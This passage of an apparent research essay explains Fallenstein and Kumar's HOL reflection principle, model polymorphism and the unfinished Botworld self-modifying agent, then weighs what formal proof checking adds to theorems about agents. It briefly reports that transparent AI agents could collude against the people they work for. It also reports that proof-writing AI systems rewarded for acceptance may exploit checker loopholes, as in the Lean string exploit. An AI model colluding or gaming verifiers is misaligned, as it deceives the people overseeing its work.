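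The paper uses two copies of this logic. Fallenstein and Kumar prove their theorems in *outer HOL*, and those theorems are about *inner HOL*. A formula of inner HOL is a syntax tree, and provability is a property of such trees. Let ⌜φ⌝ be the tree for the sentence φ, and let □φ now mean that inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝.

John Harrison first formalized HOL within itself, and Kumar and others extended his work to include defined constants and types. They also proved in outer HOL that inner HOL is sound, meaning that every formula provable in inner HOL is true in all of its models. A model assigns a nonempty set to each type and an element of that set to each term of the type.

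These sets have to belong to some universe of sets. Outer HOL cannot prove that it has a type large enough to serve as this universe, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore take an unspecified type μ and assume that its size is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. A cardinal is the size of a set, and one of this kind has three properties:

- It is uncountable, meaning larger than the set of natural numbers.
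- It is regular: a union of fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, is itself smaller than μ.
- It is a strong limit: if a set is smaller than μ, the set of all its subsets is also smaller than μ.

The usual ways of building larger sets from smaller ones never reach this size, and if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. Fallenstein and Kumar prove in HOL4 that a type of this size has a membership relation satisfying the set-theoretic axioms that the soundness theorem needs. The earlier work assumed those axioms directly. The new assumption is stronger than necessary, but set theorists have long studied it, so readers can judge it more easily.

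### Matching the inner and outer meanings

If inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, the soundness theorem implies that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model. This establishes φ itself only if ⌜φ⌝ means in the model what φ means in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar connect the two meanings with a function, `to_inner`, which maps the objects of each outer type to sets in μ. For each type, they choose an arbitrary function that matches its objects one-to-one with the elements of some set in μ. They tag each image with its type so that objects of different types never have the same image. Truth values and functions need separate treatment because the semantics of HOL already fixes how a model represents them.

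For any suitable term, a program can then prove a *certificate theorem*, which states that the value of the inner term in the model is the image of the outer term's value. For Suc x, the successor of x, it works as follows:

1. The program translates Suc x into a syntax tree.
2. It assumes that the model interprets the symbol "Suc" as the image of the successor function, and the variable "x" as the image of x.
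3. It applies a general theorem about function application: if the values of two trees are the images of f and x, then the value of the tree for "f applied to x" is the image of f(x).
4. It concludes that the value of ⌜Suc x⌝ is the image of Suc x.

The program handles longer terms the same way, starting with their smallest parts. It then removes the assumptions made in step 2. The user supplies a list of the definitions the term depends on, and the program repeats these definitions in inner HOL. After each one, it adjusts the model to give the new symbol its intended interpretation. The adjusted model still satisfies the definitions because they hold in outer HOL.

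Some constants are polymorphic, such as a function that gives the length of a list of any type. Each has infinitely many instances, so the program adjusts the model only for the finitely many that occur in the term. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), polymorphism caused the most important difficulty that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious.

### Deriving "if φ is provable, then φ"

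Let I(μ) be the assumption that μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than HOL's basic infinite type, called `ind`. The reflection principle for a sentence φ takes four steps:

1. Assume I(μ) and □φ.
2. By the soundness theorem, ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model of inner HOL, including the one the program has built.
3. By the certificate theorem, the truth value of ⌜φ⌝ in this model is the image of φ's truth value in outer HOL.
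4. Therefore φ holds.

Outer HOL thus proves

I(μ) → (□φ → φ).

The program can derive this for any sentence φ that does not mention μ, even a false one. If φ is false, the theorem implies that inner HOL does not prove it, provided that I(μ) holds. In a more general version, φ(v) is a formula with a numerical parameter v, and for every v, if inner HOL proves φ for the numeral that denotes v, then φ(v) holds.

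Löb's theorem applies when a theory proves □φ → φ and the box stands for provability in that same theory. Here outer HOL can prove □φ → φ only by assuming I(μ), while the box stands for provability without that assumption.

Outer HOL always needs one more strongly inaccessible cardinal than inner HOL, even if φ has the form I(μ) → ψ, so that a proof of φ in inner HOL amounts to a proof of ψ from the large-cardinal assumption. The program requires every unspecified type in φ to be smaller than μ, so if φ mentions μ itself, the resulting theorem assumes that μ is smaller than μ, which is impossible. The program does accept I(ν) → ψ, where ν is a different type, but the resulting theorem then assumes two strongly inaccessible cardinals, with ν smaller than μ.

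### General theorems and theorems about one sentence

HOL4 has checked some parts of this argument once for all formulas, and it checks others anew for each sentence.

| Claim | What it covers | What HOL4 has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models | All formulas of inner HOL | One theorem |
| A strongly inaccessible type provides the required set theory | Every such type | One theorem |
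| The value of "f applied to x" is the image of f(x) | All functions and arguments with matching values | One theorem |
| The inner and outer meanings agree | One given term | A new theorem for each term |
| I(μ) → (□φ → φ) | One given sentence, or one formula with a numerical parameter | A new theorem for each |
| The program succeeds for every suitable sentence | All suitable sentences | Nothing; the paper explains why it should |

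No single theorem of outer HOL can state the reflection principle for all sentences. Outer HOL can quantify over syntax trees, but stating that every provable tree represents a true sentence would require defining truth for outer HOL's sentences in outer HOL itself, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

The program consists of about 1,800 lines in the programming language ML, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs. As with automation in Lean, users do not have to trust the program, because the kernel checks every theorem the program produces.

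For each sentence φ that a user gives the program, HOL4 checks the implication I(μ) → (□φ → φ). The check doesn't assume that a large cardinal exists, because that assumption, I(μ), is part of the implication. Anyone who wants to use □φ → φ alone has to accept that such a cardinal exists.

### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the use of reflection with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If updates cannot change the replacement mechanism, engineers need the reflection principle only once, to show that a proved update is safe. If updates can change the mechanism, the new version needs a reflection principle to justify its own successor, and so on for later versions.

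Model polymorphism is a version of parametric polymorphism that makes repeated reflection possible. It uses a hierarchy of large-cardinal assumptions, LCA(t):

- LCA(0) means that μ is at least as large as `ind`.
- LCA(t + 1) means that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset that satisfies LCA(t).

LCA(3), for example, requires three strongly inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. Now let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. A system installs v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of the sentence

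∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)).

For every v, Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves that if inner HOL proves this sentence, then

∀t (LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)).

The proof uses LCA(t + 1) to construct a model of inner HOL in which LCA(t) is true. Inner HOL proves that LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v), so Safe(t, v) is also true in that model, and a certificate theorem then establishes it in outer HOL. This is called "model polymorphism" because the model may differ for each t.

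Engineers can use this to verify the first system, v₀:

1. They prove Safe(0, v₀) by verifying everything except the replacement mechanism.
2. To prove Safe(t + 1, v₀), they have to show that Safe(t, v) holds for every v that v₀ would install.
3. v₀ installs v only after receiving the required proof. By the reflection theorem, LCA(t + 1) therefore implies Safe(t, v).
4. So LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).
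5. Steps 1 and 4 together give ∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀)).

The conclusion has the same form as the sentence v₀ requires for its successors, so the same argument inside inner HOL can justify a successor that keeps the replacement mechanism. Reflection uses up one cardinal, but after an update, the argument also has one fewer update to cover.

This argument guarantees safety for t updates if LCA(t) holds. A guarantee for every number of updates needs LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of cardinal, would provide a model where this is true. A strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would also be enough. The arithmetical version of parametric polymorphism needed no such assumption.

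The existing theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that everything the new checker accepts was also provable with the old one. A replacement can therefore make proofs shorter or faster to check, but it cannot prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version of HOL that would instead require a proof that the new checker accepts only true statements, so users could also switch to a stronger checker.

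### The unfinished Botworld agent

The 2015 paper does not include a self-replacing system. An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy, quoted by Soares, said the approach might fail in unexpected ways at a larger scale. The reviewer added that Fallenstein and Kumar had defined proofs in inner HOL but apparently had not written an executable proof checker within HOL, which a self-updating program would need. Soares agreed, and said MIRI wanted to test its ideas by implementing them and to encourage program verification researchers to develop tools for systems that change themselves.

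Kumar led a follow-up project with a grant of $36,750. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, the project was to implement a toy model of agents that reason about modifying themselves. Its environment was Botworld, a grid-based simulation in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and program other robots. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe the task as making an agent that can turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same general design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed.

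By January 2017 they had formalized Botworld, designed a suggester-verifier agent and proved part of its correctness. The library for model polymorphism was still unfinished, as was Candle, the verified theorem prover on which the agent depended. They had also run into two difficulties:

- The agent has to run whatever suggester it contains. The researchers inserted the suggester's code directly into the agent's program, because a verified way to evaluate new code while a program runs was still a research problem.
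- The suggester's proofs have to refer to an internal copy of Botworld, a utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism. These require many definitions, and the running time of the 2015 program grew faster than the number of definitions. The researchers had begun an alternative that introduced as many of them as possible as axioms.

The team judged that a complete agent was possible but would take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. In March 2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reported Kumar's view that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. Kumar said the team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would require. Neither his account nor any later publication found as of December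 2026 reports a finished agent, so the project apparently never reached its goal.

One of the missing tools now exists. *Candle* (2025) presents a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, with a proof that every fact it exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the machine code that runs. Candle also runs a verified compiler internally to execute new code, which probably removes much of the first difficulty. It does not supply the library for model polymorphism or the proof about the Botworld agent. Language models can now write most of a large formal development, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues, so completing the agent would probably take much less human work today than Kumar and Fallenstein estimated.

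The later hobby project *svenvs*, by emberian, also uses HOL4 and Candle to verify self-modifying systems. It assumes reflection for a logically stronger successor because building the LCA part of Fallenstein and Kumar's code required more computing resources than were available. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* independently argues that self-modifying systems should have to supply a proof with each change. Its abstract cites progress in verification and large language models as reasons to reconsider the idea, but does not mention a formalization of MIRI's proposals.

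### Probabilistic reflection

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a way for a system to describe its own beliefs using probabilities. A language with a truth predicate for its own sentences can express the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". They asked whether a language could instead contain a symbol, Pr, for the probabilities a system assigns to that language's sentences.

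Let P(φ) be the probability the system actually assigns to φ. Their reflection principle states that, for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not necessarily of their exact values. This avoids the paradox. Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. If P(G) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of this, and therefore of G. If P(G) were above 1/2, it would be certain that G is false. So P(G) must be 1/2. The system is then certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) lies within any given distance of 1/2, but it assigns probability 1/2 to the claim that the value is below 1/2.

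To prove that such an assignment exists, Christiano and colleagues start from a consistent theory that has no axioms about Pr. They consider the set of all *coherent* assignments, those that obey the laws of probability and give the theory's axioms probability 1.

1. For each coherent assignment P, let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b, written with Pr in place of P.
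2. f(P) is not empty. Any model of the theory can interpret Pr as P, and the assignment that gives probability 1 to everything true in this model belongs to f(P).
3. f(P) is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of its members also belongs to it.
4. If a sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, … converges to P, and members of f(P₁), f(P₂), … converge to Q, then Q belongs to f(P). The strict inequalities are essential here, because if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for all large n.
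5. The set of coherent assignments is convex and compact, so an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives an assignment P that belongs to f(P).

This P satisfies the reflection principle, but the proof does not provide an algorithm for computing P's probabilities. No formalization of the proof had been found as of December 2026. A formal version would need to define coherent assignments over a language with Pr, prove that they form a compact set, and supply the fixed-point theorem.

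Even a computable version of the probabilistic system would not have solved the problem of trusting successors. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

MIRI's research on probabilities for mathematical sentences soon moved to *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and keeps revising them. Its defining property is that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Its probabilities at each stage are computable, unlike those assigned by Christiano and colleagues.

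Kumar told Creighton that logical inductors might offer a satisfactory form of self-referential reasoning, and Kumar and Fallenstein had already suggested extending the suggester-verifier design to support them. As a research direction, logical induction has therefore replaced probabilistic reflection more than it has replaced model polymorphism. It specifies how an agent can form beliefs about computations, including its own, but the agent also needs a rule for deciding when those beliefs justify building a successor.

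## Would formal checking change confidence?

A published theorem about proof-based agents can mislead its readers in four ways:

- Its proof contains a wrong step.
- Its proof depends on an assumption that the author did not state or did not justify.
- Its formal statement differs from what the author meant.
- It is correct and means what the author meant, but real agents are too unlike the ones it describes.

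Barring rare bugs, a proof assistant's kernel catches wrong steps. It also exposes hidden assumptions, because Lean rejects a proof until someone states them as hypotheses or axioms. But the kernel cannot check whether an assumption about the world, or about another proof system, is true. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute estimates that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

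The kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3). Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement in the example is false because a, b and c can all be 0. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof of one of Paul Erdős's problems by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

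Whether a theorem bears on real agents depends on what those agents are like, which no kernel examines.

### An illustrative calculation

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) estimates the chance that a scientific argument is sound by multiplying three probabilities: that its background theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. A similar calculation works for a prediction, based on a theorem about FairBot_k, that two particular programs will cooperate. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and each probability assumes that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

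| Condition | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct, including its assumptions | 95% | 99.9% |
| The formal statement says what its author meant | 98% | 98% |
| The theorem describes the two programs | 20% | 20% |
| All three | 18.6% | 19.6% |

Formal checking cuts the doubt about the proof from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, but it raises confidence in the whole argument by only one percentage point. Evidence that raised the third figure from 20 to 30 percent would bring that confidence to 27.9 percent without any checking.

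Even the gain in confidence in the theorem itself may be smaller than the first row suggests, because a theorem can be true when its published proof is wrong. If four out of five flawed proofs had true theorems, a reader who was 95 percent sure of the proof could be 99 percent sure of the theorem before anyone checked the proof.

Small doubts matter more when someone needs extreme confidence. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Fallenstein's agent that modifies itself billions of times needs a risk closer to one in a billion, so an unchecked proof would not be good enough. But a one in a thousand doubt about the model would raise the risk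 just as much, and checking the proof would not remove that doubt.

### The four failures in the agent results

Wrong steps are rare in this literature. The pen-and-paper proofs about FairBot and PrudentBot hold up, and Barasz and Herreshoff's solver gives the same results. The clearest wrong step is in Jeroslow's older proof about the second incompleteness theorem. The mistake about DIMCID was in an answer that nobody had proved.

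Hidden or unproved assumptions caused more trouble. Critch's general theorem needed a stronger hypothesis than the published one, and Duclaux and colleagues had to replace the assumption that proof verification scales linearly. Bounded PrudentBot's cooperation depends on an open question about the length of consistency proofs. These discoveries changed the conditions under which the results hold, but FairBot_k still cooperates with its copy. A language model found the gap in Critch's proof by auditing the problem informally, so a proof assistant was not always necessary.

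A formal statement can be wrong without producing any warning. In the attempts to write Löb's theorem as ordinary code, the faulty Agda version compiled, and a person had to notice the mistake.

Formal checking has hardly reduced the largest doubts, which are about real agents. Nobody knows how large k must be before two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. Levine calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept for a setting where programs can be fully transparent to one another. He adds that such transparency could also help AI agents collude against the people they work for, so even a theorem that applied to real agents would not by itself be good news. Soares and the reviewers accepted the mathematics of the Löbian obstacle but disagreed about its importance.

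### What large formalizations find

The most ambitious formalization so far covers the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that translating it into Lean exposed problems in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as typos, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. Another 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, say they found an issue in a published argument for this theorem and took a different route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, concludes that the theorem is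 true even though the proof was wrong.

Smaller projects have had similar experiences. According to a Chinese news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a team in China formalized four theorems from the same classification. The team had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic texts and corrected slips in symbols and subscripts. Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found*, repeats a report that Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof while helping to translate it for a computer, and that mathematicians quickly fixed it.

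An example from economics is closer to the hidden assumptions in the agent results. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's verification system flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann had stated but never proved in a 1976 theorem. The economist Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, called colleagues about it. They reacted as if the assumption were obvious and Aumann must have known it was true.

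These cases fit a pattern described in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects anecdotes about mistakes in mathematics. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. The mathematician Ralph Boas reportedly said that most new results in the papers he handled as an editor were true, although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. As the essay notes, this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has measured these rates systematically.

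Mathematicians formalize famous theorems first, and many people have used those theorems and would probably have noticed if they were false. Few people have read MIRI's technical reports on tiling agents, and fewer have built on them. The good record of famous theorems under formal checking is therefore weaker evidence about those reports than about Löb's theorem.

### Proofs written by AI agents

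Claude wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues. A proof that passes Lean's kernel is valid whoever wrote it, but its origin still matters because a system rewarded for accepted proofs may find unusual ways to get them accepted.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows one such way. One of Lean's functions extracts part of a string. For an enormous starting position, its logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole string. A few lines of code used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used a command that trusts Lean's compiler, and the list of axioms showed this.

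Bugs in Lean's kernel are harder to guard against, but a second checker helps. After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an AI specialized in cybersecurity found several more kernel bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that developers have fixed them all and that the independent checker nanoda would have caught every one. For proofs about agents, listing the axioms and running a current version of nanoda should remove most of the remaining doubt about the steps.

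Definitions need a different kind of attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of which came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

Checking definitions can take even a careful reader a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof exists, since a wrong list of groups would probably make the theorem false. Similarly, Duclaux and colleagues' results agree with earlier proofs by hand about FairBot_k, CUPOD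 and CIMCIC, which gives some support to their definitions. This agreement would not reveal a mistake that left those results unchanged.

Someone who only wants to know whether the final theorem is true can read its statement alone. Asher (2026) found in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* that Anthropic's AI-written proof establishes the right theorem, but that some intermediate results are narrower than in their source papers or use different definitions. Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result, such as the bound on verification in the proof system S, should therefore read its Lean statement instead of assuming it matches a familiar theorem.

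AI systems also make conceptual mistakes that the compiler doesn't catch. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher describes using Claude Code in 2025 to formalize an old paper about concurrent programs. Claude Code occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into the comments and later relied on them. More than 60 percent of the resulting Lean code was definitions, so the researcher trusted the theorems but was much less sure that they were about the right things. AI systems have become far better at writing Lean since then, but a correct proof still doesn't show that its definitions are right. Someone has to read them, and Duclaux and colleagues' list of ten definitions makes that manageable.

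### The case against more checking

The proofs about unlimited FairBots take only a few lines given Löb's theorem, which logicians have studied for seventy years. If the theorems are almost certainly true, it seems more useful to ask whether they describe anything real.

In the online essay *Agent foundations*, Altair defends studying agents mathematically without experiments. He argues that researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only an understanding of it, much as Alan Turing could work out the theory of computation without running experiments. A critic replies that computation may be unusual in having such a neat mathematical theory, and asks whether theories of agency explain anything about humans or existing AI models, which researchers can study now. The critic adds that mathematics gives an impression of rigour that is unjustified until someone shows that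 the model fits the problem. If the critic is right, machine-checking could do some harm by strengthening that impression without improving the fit.

A commenter on *why theorems a brief defence* makes the same point with a story. A team has a machine-checked proof that its training process will produce a safe AI. The proof uses differential equations, which treat training as a continuous process, but real training moves in steps. One step takes the system in a direction the equations did not predict, and the resulting AI is dangerous. The post's author replies that such a theorem assumes too much, and that researchers should begin with assumptions that describe the actual world, test them, and gradually prove stronger results. The theory of algorithms idealizes computers too, and its results carry over to real machines with minor adjustments.

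The work on FairBot has partly followed this advice. Critch replaced the unlimited search with a limited one, and Duclaux and colleagues added programs with only partial information about their opponents. Each change brought the theorem closer to a program that someone could run. But all these programs are short, handwritten and fully specified. An AI system trained on data has no comparable definition from which to prove what it will do, and more work of this kind in Lean would not provide one.

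### The case for more checking

Short arguments about provability are easier to get wrong than their length suggests. Paulson began formalizing the second incompleteness theorem after a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved it rigorously (*A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, 2021). He came to sympathize with this view because most published proofs had substantial gaps. Even the unusually detailed exposition he followed contained mistakes. One of its axioms for "or" used "and", which was itself defined in terms of "or", though Paulson could easily repair this circularity.

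Logics related to GL have a worse record. Logicians often want to prove *cut elimination*, which says that anything provable with the help of intermediate lemmas is also provable without them. *Semantic Cut Elimination for the Logic of Bunched Implications, Formalized in Coq* (2021) lists incorrect proofs of this property for several logics. Other researchers found correct proofs for some of them, but some versions of bi-intuitionistic logic turned out not to have the property, although logicians had believed they did. So when a proof of a result about a proof system is wrong, it isn't safe to assume that the result is still true.

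Formal checking can also confirm a disputed proof. Silvio Valentini published a proof of cut elimination for GL, but other logicians claimed that it had a gap, and several wrote alternative proofs. According to *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (2026), a formalization settled the dispute by showing that Valentini had been right.

Formalization sometimes produces new mathematics too. Axiom reports a new result in group theory from the classification project. Duclaux and colleagues' solution of FairBot_k's match against CUPOD is another example. A person who has to define every part of a model may also notice that it leaves out something important. Formalization can therefore indirectly change a reader's view of whether the theorem applies to real agents, even though the kernel's check of the proof cannot.

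For FairBot and PrudentBot with unlimited searches, the critics are right that another check would change little. Formal checking matters more for the bounded results because they depend on delicate claims about proof length, a published version needed correction, and the Lean proof removed an assumption that a reasonable reader could have doubted. Someone who was unsure whether bounded cooperation works at all should now be considerably more confident that it does, at least for the system S.

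### Where checking would tell the most, and its cost

Another check is most informative where an error is fairly likely and would matter. Errors are most likely in the infinite sequences of theories for tiling agents. Their proofs switch between what a theory proves and what is true of it, and a small change in the axioms makes the whole sequence inconsistent. No solver has confirmed them by a different method. Fallenstein's variant that avoids ZFC would be a good one to check first.

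Critch's theorem about G-fair agents would be the next result to check, because the current Lean theorem does not cover it. For the Löbian obstacle, it would be most useful to write the missing formal model of one agent building another.

We would learn more about real programs from an explicit threshold for FairBot_k than from any of these. If the threshold were astronomically high in every reasonable system, the theorem would apply only to programs that nobody can run.

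Such projects now take much less time. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude completed its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 after about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms. Fifteen people had spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. The Chinese team formalized it and three later theorems in about seven months.

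A note as short as Fallenstein's would probably take days or weeks to formalize with Saitou and Noguchi's library and current AI systems. Computing power should not be an obstacle either, because a formalization about tiling agents would be far smaller than the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile that proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

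Most of the remaining work would fall to someone who understands both the logic and the agents it is meant to describe. For parametric polymorphism, that person would have to read the definition of one theory and one rule for approving successors, perhaps a page of Lean. A formal model of how one agent builds another would take longer to judge, because there is no established definition to compare it with.
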